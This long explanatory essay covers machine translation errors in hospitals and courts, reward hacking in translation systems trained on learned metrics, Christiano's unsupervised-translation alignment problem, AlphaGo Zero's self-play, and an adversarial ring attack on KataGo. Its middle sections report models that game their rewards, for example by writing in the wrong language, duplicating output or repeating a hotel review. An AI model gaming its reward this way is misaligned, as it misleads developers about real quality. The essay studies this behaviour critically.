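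Speech is harder still. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages from real consultations, including the hesitations, each translated into six languages. An investigator read the passages aloud to the early-2026 version of the app, while trained interpreters worked from recordings. Other translators then put both sets of results back into English. A clinician found medically significant errors in 33.3 per cent of the app's translations and 4.8 per cent of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3 per cent in both Spanish and Vietnamese, and 42.9 per cent in each of Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. Translating back into English can introduce errors, but this applied to the interpreters' translations too.

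Language models have done well in some hospital tests. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 real instructions into Spanish. Physicians and medical interpreters found all of them clinically acceptable, after a brief disagreement about how to translate "concussion". In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared three tools in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Human translators found potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none from ChatGPT-4. However, the comparison covered only four instructions and used the versions available in September 2024.

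These studies measure expected harm. None of them followed patients home to see whether anyone took the wrong dose or missed an appointment.

### Courts, asylum claims and the rules on human review

Legal errors are harder to count because a court that relies on a bad translation may never find out. In 2017, a British court noticed the problem during a hearing in which a Chinese national testified with Google Translate as the only available interpreter. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay reports that faulty communication forced the court to adjourn.

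People have fewer chances to notice a translation error in an asylum claim. Officials often compare an applicant's written statement with later interviews and treat contradictions as a sign of lying. A fluent addition like "North Korea's" could create such a contradiction, and an applicant who can't read the translated statement would have no way to explain it. A human interpreter can make the same mistake, but the applicant can ask the interpreter what was meant.

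In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and its regulations require a qualified human translator to review some machine translations in health care. According to Martos and colleagues, this applies when accuracy is essential, when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language, or when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care. That would cover most discharge instructions. The rule permits machine translation as a first draft and sets no error rate below which review becomes unnecessary.

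Following it takes time that hospitals often lack. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received their instructions in it. For many patients, the realistic alternative to an unchecked machine translation is instructions in English. Taira and colleagues recommend giving patients the English text, having an interpreter explain it aloud, and asking patients to repeat the instructions in their own words. Their answers can reveal misunderstandings that nobody would have found in the written translation.

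### When translations become training data

Small languages have a further problem, because a bad translation published today may end up in the training data for later translation systems. A Google spokesperson told Motherboard that Google Translate learns from examples of translations on the web. Suppose a charity machine-translates its English website into a small language and publishes the result unchecked. A later crawl collects both versions as if a person had translated them. A network trained on that pair learns to reproduce the translation's mistakes, and other people use the network to publish more pages.

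The size of the language matters because smaller languages have less good text to dilute the bad. In an invented example, 30,000 machine-translated pages would make up 0.3 per cent of a collection with 10 million human-written pages, but 75 per cent of one with 10,000. Small languages are also likely to start with worse translations, as the Dinka scores suggest.

Experiments provide evidence for part of this loop. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that particular patterns of noise in training text produce particular kinds of hallucination. They also found that hallucinations increase when networks are trained on machine output, which developers often do on purpose. In back-translation, a network translates real text from the target language into the source language to create extra sentence pairs. In distillation,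 a new network learns from the translations of an existing one. Machine output from the web enters training data by accident, and developers can try to filter it out, so these experiments do not show how fast the loop would run.

Filtering is difficult, however. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for traces of translation in text that language models had written directly in other languages. A classifier labelled 60.2 per cent of the German passages from Google's Gemini as translated, while a native speaker who read a small sample labelled none of it as translated. A developer who relied on human readers might therefore let machine-made text through. Using the classifier instead might mean throwing away text that nobody had translated, which would also do harm in a language with only 10,000 good pages.

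### Would better accuracy solve this?

One can reasonably object that these are ordinary product failures, which engineers can reduce with better data and models, without a new theory of AI risk. After the 2017 arrest, a Facebook manager apologised and said that the company's translations were "getting better each day" (Gizmodo, *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*). The Spanish results support this view, because they show that software has roughly matched professional translators on real medical text for one of the most widely used languages.

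Progress has been less steady for Somali. Bansal and colleagues tested Google Translate on the same Somali sentences, and its BLEU score into English was 38 in 2023, 20 in 2025 and 40 in 2026. A clinic that tested the service in 2023 and then relied on it would have had no warning of the drop.

Another, more general reply is that people check less as accuracy rises. Suppose a system makes serious errors in 8 per cent of translations and people check nine out of ten. In 1,000 translations there are 80 errors, of which 8 reach somebody unchecked. An improved system with an error rate of 2 per cent makes only 20 errors. If people keep checking nine out of ten translations, 2 errors go unchecked, but if they check only half, 10 do. The improved system causes more harm than the old one once people leave more than 40 per cent of its translations unchecked.

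The evidence on whether people really relax that much is indirect. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting in health care, reports that patients often feel reassured even by imperfect AI interpretation, while clinicians worry about errors. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested commercial language models on the ancient Greek physician Galen. The models usually produced good first drafts, but where the Greek text was corrupt they could confidently turn it into nonsense that a human translator would have flagged. Both findings make misplaced trust plausible, but the reply depends on whether people check less after a system improves, and neither paper measures that.

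The objection is right about the kind of harm. People could correct these systems once they noticed a fault, and when Motherboard sent Google one of the eerie messages, it disappeared from the service. But faults are hard to notice. A hospital could use the network's confidence score to choose which sentences a human translator reads first, and it would matter little if a third of the flagged sentences turned out to be fine. The score would probably be less useful for catching an addition like "North Korea's", which fits its context so well that a language model may assign it a high probability.

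## Can a translation system pursue the wrong goal?

The mistranslations in hospitals and on Facebook came from networks that performed poorly at their task. A network can also score very well on its training measure and still translate badly, because the measure was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. A translator in use only produces probable text, so it is a stretch to say that it "pursues" a goal. But training adjusts its weights to raise a number, and people have to choose that number. Safety researchers worry about that choice in far more capable systems. In translation, the results are on record, and anyone who reads both languages can check them.

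### Google's reward experiment

Wu and colleagues saw two drawbacks in ordinary training, which only makes the human translator's wording more probable. The objective did not match BLEU, the score by which researchers judged the finished system, and it did nothing to make a near miss more probable than nonsense. So once ordinary training had finished, they tried a round of reinforcement learning. Its objective is the expected reward:

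O(θ) = Σ Σ P(Y | X; θ) × r(Y, Y*)

The outer sum runs over the sentence pairs in the training data, and the inner sum runs over possible translations Y. The reward r scores Y against the human translation Y*. No program can list every possible translation, so Google's program used samples. It estimated the average reward from 15 samples and subtracted that average from each translation's reward, so that a translation became more probable only if its reward was above the average. To keep training stable, the team also mixed in a little of the old objective.

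They used GLEU for r, a relative of BLEU that suits single sentences better. The program collects every run of one to four tokens in the candidate and in the human translation, and counts the runs that match. Precision is the share of the candidate's runs that match, recall is the share of the human translation's runs that match, and GLEU is the lower of the two. For example, the human translation "the patient should not take aspirin" has 18 such runs if each word is one token.

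| Candidate | Matching runs | Precision | Recall | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take aspirin | 9 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| aspirin must be avoided by the patient | 4 | 4/22 = 0.18 | 4/18 = 0.22 | 0.18 |

The dangerous sentence scores almost three times as high as the correct one. Suppose the network gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.7 and the dangerous one 0.3. The expected reward is then 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.28. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the expected reward rises to 0.37, so the change counts as an improvement under the reward used for training.

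Real training would not usually go this way, because a word-for-word match with the human translation scores 1 and a translator that kept dropping "not" would lose points on average. But the reward still ranks these two sentences in the wrong order, and no one could detect the mistake from the reward alone.

Google tested the method on English to French. Eight networks working together scored 40.35 BLEU before the extra training and 41.16 after it. Human raters then compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average score fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may have been too few, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people see as quality.

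The raters also scored the older phrase-based system in the same test, which allows a rough check. That system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so the neural system gained 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points over it. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points should have raised the rating by about 0.14. The ratings showed no such rise, but a sample of 500 could miss a difference that small, and the experiment cannot separate the three explanations. For English to German, the extra training slightly lowered the BLEU score on the final test, from 24.67 to 24.60. Google left the extra training out of its production tests because it was unclear whether the training improved translations or only the score.

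It is also unclear how much networks learn from the reward in such training. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English network with a BLEU-based reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

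Their explanation is that a trained network mostly samples tokens that already have a high probability, and a positive reward tends to raise the probability of whatever it sampled. The most probable tokens therefore gain probability whether or not they are right, and this alone can raise BLEU a little. Better tokens with lower probabilities are rarely sampled. In about half of the contexts, the right token was not among the network's top three, and in simulations the method made the right token the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable.

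Choshen and colleagues also found that learning stopped when they subtracted a baseline so that the expected reward was zero. Google had subtracted the average reward and still saw BLEU rise in French, so their result may not apply to Google's experiment. But it suggests that training in those years could barely make a translation system pursue any reward, so the danger of it pursuing the wrong one was mostly theoretical.

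### When the score is another neural network

BLEU and GLEU are crude, but nonsense rarely scores well on them because a translation has to share words with a human one to get a high score. Researchers have since built learned scores, neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations. These can give a good paraphrase a high score, and some need no human translation to compare against, which makes them attractive for languages where few translations exist. But they can be unreliable on translations unlike the ones people rated. A system trained to raise such a score will try outputs of this kind, and if the score is too high for some of them, training makes them more common.

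*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an English-to-German translator trained to raise its score on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. The BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent, but the BLEU score fell to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the translator produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the obliging staff, and for another 386 it produced a copy that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave the review 0.83 when the human translation was "May the sunshine always be with you", and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a".

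The translator's training data contained many hotel reviews, so it produced such text easily. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT failed to penalize the review because its own training data came from similar sources. Another learned score, BARTScore, rewarded a translator for repeating "Mallorca!" over and over. COMET, which later translators have used widely, was much more robust under the same training, so a collapse is not inevitable.

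This is reward hacking: the measured reward goes up while the thing it was meant to measure does not. It has become more relevant as reinforcement learning has improved. Translators now often start as general language models, and *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes one that earned its reward from BLEU, from a learned score called COMETKiwi, or from the sum of the two. A common training method samples a group of translations for each sentence and gives each one an advantage:

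A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

This training method makes translations with a positive advantage more probable. In 2026, two teams found that its results can depend heavily on the choice of reward.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation for languages with little training data. They rewarded a model with MetricX, a learned score that can be computed from just the source and the translation. MetricX had been the leading score of its kind in a 2024 competition, but it is barely affected by which language a translation is in. The share of the model's outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67 per cent before training to 92.43 per cent afterwards. In one example of English-to-Chinese translation, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08, on a scale from −25 to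 0 where 0 is perfect.

During training, a much smaller model learned to exploit another loophole by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also use a human translation for comparison, which it receives as more text in the same input, so it treated the second copy as a matching human translation. The larger models never did this.

The model did not need to understand the scoring to learn to repeat itself, though to a human reader the result looks like deliberate cheating. If a few samples happened to contain repetition and scored above their group's average, training would make repetition more common, and over many rounds it would come to dominate the output.

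Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *GRRM*. They built several reward models from Chinese-English examples and used them to train a translator on data in ten languages. With a reward model that scored each translation individually, Chinese-to-English quality rose from 85.50 to 89.01, as judged by a separate language model. But the average for English into seven European languages fell from 65.71 to 8.15 because the translator tended to answer in English, and a developer who tested only Chinese to English would have missed this.

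Other learned scores did no such damage in the same experiment. Training on BLEURT raised the seven-language average to 82.00, and training on COMETKiwi raised it to 75.40. The harm depends on whether the score has a flaw that the particular translator can learn to exploit, which is hard to know before training.

### Patching the reward

Both teams repaired the damage. Liu and colleagues gave any output in the wrong language the worst possible score, −25. For the rest, they added a measure of how completely the words of the source and the translation match up, to catch omissions and additions:

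reward = MetricX + 20 × word match

This fix could also be gamed, because copying words straight from the source produces an excellent word match, and the language-identification program often missed sentences that mixed two languages. The team therefore added another program to remove text in the wrong language before scoring. In the end, 4.44 per cent of outputs were in the wrong language. Translations averaged 65 tokens, compared with 62 for human translations and 40 after training on MetricX alone.

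In comparisons of translations from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the repaired model 42 per cent of the time and the original 24 per cent. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 per cent. They called the rest ties. So reinforcement learning on a learned score can produce a better translator once the reward is good enough.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward model to compare a whole group of translations side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, which makes an answer in the wrong language stand out. The seven-language average rose to 83.86. They acknowledge that a ranking can reward the best translation in a group even when the whole group is poor.

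A simpler precaution is to combine scores that have different weaknesses. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) averages COMETKiwi with a second score, LaBSE, to guard against fluent but unfaithful output. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.53 over 5,060 translations, so an output that exploits one has a fair chance of doing badly on the other.

### Measuring success with the same score

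Slightly worse wording is much harder to catch than output in the wrong language, especially if developers judge a translator by the same score that shaped it. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. They had a translator produce 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence and used COMET to choose among them. The COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. A gain of that size would ordinarily mean that people prefer the new system more than nine times in ten, but the score on another metric, BLEU, fell from 44.46 to 40.21.

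Earlier studies found that people tend to like translations chosen with such scores, so part of the gain is probably real, but the COMET figure cannot show how much. Checking the result with a different learned score is of limited help, because most of these scores come from similar data and networks. When the team used BLEURT to choose translations, this also distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences, though less strongly.

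The organisers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, similarly warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use quality scores to choose their outputs. They said human evaluation would replace the ranking.

By 2026 developers were turning to large language models to judge translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, says that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the comparison from that year's competition. On a combined measure of agreement with people, a judge based on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830, a simple count of shared letter sequences scored 0.746, and xCOMET scored 0.681.

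Better judges do not remove the interference, since Pombal and colleagues found the same effect with two language-model judges. Tencent built its own judge both to measure progress and to guide development, which risks repeating the problem. The company's claim that its new translator cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43 per cent relies on that judge.

Human judgement is noisy too. When Tencent asked ten annotators to score the same translations from 0 to 100, their scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. The automatic judge's scores varied by only 3 points when it repeated the scoring, but consistent scores can still be wrong. To check, developers have to ask people who read both languages.

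### A language nobody can check

In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how to train a model to translate when no one speaks both languages. Suppose we have a great deal of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language, but no translations between them. We train a language model on the mixture until it is fluent in both. In some sense the model must have learned a lot about what Klingon words mean, but we still need a way to train it to explain those meanings as well as it can.

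Christiano wanted a translation system to do more than return one sentence for each sentence it is given. A helpful translator would also explain, for example, that an expression is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word seems to name a small animal, perhaps like a frog, but that this meaning is uncertain.

Human feedback is a common way to train a model towards a goal that is hard to define. People compare two outputs, and training rewards the one they prefer. Here they would compare two English explanations of a sentence they cannot read. They could judge which explanation sounded better, but a made-up explanation might sound as good as a correct one.

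In debate, a more elaborate proposal, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that they can break their disagreement down into smaller questions that the judge can settle. Suppose one model claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The evidence is a faint pattern spread over many passages, none of them decisive. To interpret any one passage, the debaters would have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as hard. The models also might not be able to cite the evidence, just as Spanish speakers cannot list all the sentences that taught them what a word means.

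Klingon represents any subject where a model has learned something from data that no person knows. Christiano's other example is a model whose output is an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. The owners may lose out to competitors who use such intuitions if they ignore it. But if they follow it, they can judge the model only by results, and it may then learn to produce good measurements instead of good outcomes, as the translation systems did with MetricX.

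### Christiano's remedy and the objections

Christiano tentatively suggested training a second model, a helper, that explains Klingon to people. A person looks at a passage of Klingon and tries to predict the next word with the helper's explanations at hand. Training rewards the helper when the person predicts well:

score = Σ log H(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, e)

Here H is the probability that the person gives to the actual next word, and e is the helper's explanation. Nobody needs to know Klingon to compute this, because the text contains the next word. Once the helper is good, people can use it to judge proposed translations, and reinforcement learning can train a translator on their judgements.

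Readers soon noticed that a helper can score well without explaining the passage. Suppose the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". In an example with invented numbers, a person with no help gives that word a probability of 0.01, for a score of −4.6. An honest explanation of the passage raises the probability to 0.3, for a score of −1.2. A helper that just announces the next word raises it to 0.95, for a score of −0.05. The least informative helper gets the best score, which is reward hacking again. A reader also described a subtler version, in which the helper claims that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person then predicts the right word but misunderstands the passage.

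A reader pointed out that false meanings will eventually lead to wrong predictions, but doubted that this would be enough. Christiano's answer was that the training needs a prior, a preference, fixed in advance, for helpers that explain what words mean. Without one, the helper could turn out to be another copy of the original model. Christiano thought that a crude prior might do for translation, but knew of no credible way to build one for complex programs in general, and called the scheme a "vague hope".

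Two other suggestions would avoid the helper. In the first, each debater could write a complete Klingon-English dictionary, and a judge could then test which was more useful on random passages. Christiano objected that running such a debate many times would take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, which is why a person with a Spanish dictionary translates badly. The second suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence beginning "The researchers analysed the Klingon phrase and concluded that it roughly means". Christiano replied that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, so they could never learn anything from it that they couldn't work out themselves.

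### Learning to translate without translations

Part of the Klingon problem is less hypothetical than it sounds. In 2017 Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained a network to translate between English and French without any pairs of matching sentences. The program started from a rough dictionary, which it built by matching words that appear in similar contexts in the two languages. It also learned to restore damaged sentences in each language, which taught it what normal English and French look like. It then translated French sentences into English and learned to recover the original French from the results.

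The first system scored 15.1 BLEU on news text, and a better one reached 28.1 in 2018. Google's network, trained on 36 million sentence pairs, had already scored 38.95 by then. A model can therefore learn much of the task from text alone, without translations.

Round-trip translation cannot replace a bilingual checker. If the program swaps "great" and "minor" in both directions, every round trip returns the original sentence, so the translation gets a perfect score despite the error. Only other patterns in the text could reveal the error, for instance if great successes and minor ones tended to appear in different kinds of story. Lample and colleagues could measure their system because people had already translated the test sentences. Christiano knew of this work and thought it impressive. But he saw no way for such methods to describe their own uncertainty, and no reason to believe that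 they extracted everything a model had learned.

Researchers who study sperm whales face something close to the real problem, because no human understands whale communication. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues worked out when translation is possible in principle without example translations to learn from. Their analysis suggests that accuracy depends on how complex the source language is and how much common ground it has with the translator's prior expectations. They also proved that the amount of source text needed can be comparable to the amount needed when training with translations. This is encouraging, but the proofs concern how much information the text contains, and don't provide a practical procedure for producing a translation or a way for a biologist to check it.

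In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on a human language, Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. They gave the models a grammar book, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, and asked them to translate. They scored the translations out of 100 with chrF, a metric closely related to chrF++, and compared the scores with those of a person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials.

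| Direction | Best language model | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The models seemed to have learned a new language from a book describing it, somewhat as an adult learner does. In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the parts of the book separately and found that almost all of the benefit came from its translated example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. They got comparable results by training an ordinary translation network on the examples.

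That makes Kalamang a poor match for Christiano's case. The example sentences exist because a linguist learned the language from its speakers, and the scores depend on translations of the same kind. With Klingon, there would be no translated examples to learn from or to score against. Both experiments show that models can gain knowledge of a language with very little help, but they don't test whether people could tell an honest report of that knowledge from a convincing false one, which was Christiano's question.

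### A wrong goal without a plan

When Christiano first described unsupervised translation as a safety problem, one reader objected that this seemed to imply a bad translation from Klingon could be dangerous. The reader thought the real point was that translation involves difficulties that also arise with more powerful AI, where they could be dangerous. Christiano agreed and changed the wording to "intent alignment", which means getting a system to try to do what people want.

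Translation systems do provide evidence on that narrower question. MetricX was a reasonable choice of reward, since it agreed with human raters better than its rivals did. It failed because training produced outputs unlike any it had been tested on. A more capable system trained on a flawed measure could fail in the same way, and its developers might not notice if they cannot judge the language or subject. Drexler's point that translation is a bounded task limits how much damage a bad translator can do, but a bounded task can still have a bad reward.

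The off-switch argument depends on the ability to plan, which these translators lack. No translator in these experiments compared the outcome of being corrected with the outcome of carrying on. Training did produce sentences that evaded a detector, such as the mixed-language ones, but only by trial and error, one sentence at a time. When Liu and colleagues changed the reward, training produced a translator that suited the new one. Nothing suggests that their model recognised when it was being tested and changed its behaviour, or that it would have tried to keep the old reward if it could.

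This is due partly to the task and not only to the network. Yang and colleagues started from a general language model, and their translator writes out its reasoning before it answers, which raised its score on a set of difficult English-to-Chinese sentences from 79.35 to 84.36. The reasoning is about idioms and word choice, because nothing else helps it translate the sentence. If developers used a similar model as an agent, with tools and a task lasting several hours, the same kind of training could reward planning as well as word choice. A translator rewarded by MetricX could write Korean when the user wanted Chinese, but it had no way to edit MetricX.

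## Do networks that learn from their own play show that AI can improve itself?

The translation programs trained by reinforcement learning depended on human sentences and a score that people had designed. Self-play needs neither, because the program learns from its own games and the rules determine who wins. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon beat every earlier version of AlphaGo. Many people thought it could improve itself without limit. Whether they were right depends on which parts of the program changed during training and which stayed as the engineers had built them.

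### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The original AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion, trained on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the game.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the announcement's companion paper in Nature, describes a single network that takes the board position as input and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for every possible move. The other is a number v that predicts the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are random when training begins.

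Before each move, a tree search tests the network's suggestions by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the predictions v for the positions that the search has reached after that move. N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves that the network rates as most probable and shifts to others when those lead to bad positions. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search finds that the first move loses a group of stones a few turns later. The search might then run 300, 1,200 and 100 simulations on the three moves, which are shares of 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06. The program chooses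 its move according to these shares.

It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, +1 or −1, and π is the search's share for each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) If the network predicted 0.2 in the example and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is 1.13, and it falls to 0.70 if the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The next search then starts from better guesses and improves on them. At regular intervals the program played the newest network against the best one so far for 400 games, and adopted the newest only if it won more than 55 per cent of them.

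Much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength comes from search. The largest version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Its network scored only 3,055 when it played without search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Its strength rose steeply for about a day, then more slowly. During training it found many standard human openings, and later dropped some of them for its own. But it learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

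Training changed only the network's weights. DeepMind's engineers had chosen its structure, the search, the loss function and the 55 per cent rule, and more games would not have changed any of these.

### Chess, shogi and what the method needs

Two months later, DeepMind applied almost the same program to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The new version, AlphaZero, dropped the 55 per cent test and the tricks that exploited the symmetry of a Go board. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that AlphaZero was still slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero, and credits it with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong.

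| Program | Self-play training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours, 21 million games | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours, 44 million games | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
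| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours, 24 million games | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games. Chess programmers also complained that Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, had played with unfavourable settings. In a fairer match of 1,000 games, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at picking which positions to search.

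AlphaZero's generality was a property of the method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

The method also relied on three features of board games. The search needs exact rules to work out what position follows each move. It needs simulation that takes almost no time, because a person finishing a game of Go every hour, day and night, would need more than 500 years to play 4.9 million games. And it needs a clear winner, because z is the only thing that ties the network's evaluations to reality. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) adds that Go is deterministic, that both players can see the whole board, and that nothing changes while a player thinks. It concludes that Go is hard only compared with other problems of the easiest kind in AI.

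In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero reduced the need for exact rules by learning to predict the consequences of moves. It still needed a game it could play millions of times and a score at the end. Translation has no readily available simulator and no clear winner. The hotel reviews that earned high scores from BLEURT illustrate how self-training can go wrong when the scoring is unreliable.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden progress

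AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, a jump both men called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance as most technology does, through many small innovations spread across many firms.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the program supported his side of the debate with Hanson. It had not needed centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, while Hanson's view implied that it would need many components from a wide market. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them. Progress was this abrupt even though people had improved and simplified the design, and Yudkowsky did not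 say that AlphaGo Zero had rewritten itself.

Hanson accepted that a single innovation sometimes matters a great deal, but replied that large innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. One capable system built around one simple tool was therefore weak evidence. Hanson would look at broadly capable systems to find out whether they need many parts, and the only clear example at the time was the human brain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that further cases of large, lumpy innovations are among the things that could change this view.

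Large language models have since provided the broader systems that Hanson asked for. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, commented on *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017). He observed that much of the post also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models in which a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's argument about simplicity. Hanson's doubt that one project would pull far ahead has held up better, because several companies have built such models at similar levels, and none has left the others behind as DeepMind did in Go.

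Yudkowsky later concluded that if simple designs become capable just by growing, AI could reach roughly human ability without any self-improvement, and might stay near that level for a while. This weakens the original case for foom. On this reading, AlphaGo Zero is some evidence of how fast capability can rise when people find the right design, but very little evidence about machines that find the design themselves.

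### Losing to a trick that amateurs can learn

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that uses the AlphaZero method and plays far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo superhuman, although amateurs easily beat their program.

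The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to surround one of the program's groups with a large ring of stones, then surrounding that ring. KataGo keeps rating its position as almost certainly won until it is too late to save the stones. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of the games when it searched ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the recorded games and won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo bot without a computer's help. The method also worked against other superhuman programs.

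Self-play leaves such gaps because each player trains only against near copies of itself. If neither side ever tries to capture a ring, misjudging rings doesn't lose games, so training doesn't correct the mistake. KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, one of which repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the ring.

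An amateur's ability to defeat a superhuman Go program offers limited reassurance to people hoping to keep control of powerful AI. Researchers could play the program over and over at no risk, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years after AlphaGo Zero. A system with a similar flaw in a hospital or a power grid would look just as dependable until somebody found it.

### Self-play in language models

As in Go, a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics, with a language model proposing steps and a proof checker, Lean, checking them. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

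AlphaProof worked from a large stock of problems written by people. Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed those as well in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their language model invents small programming exercises and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code and checks the answer. The solver earns a reward for being right, and the proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

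reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, one that it solves in seven scores 0.125, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. The exercises therefore become harder as the model improves, much as AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength.

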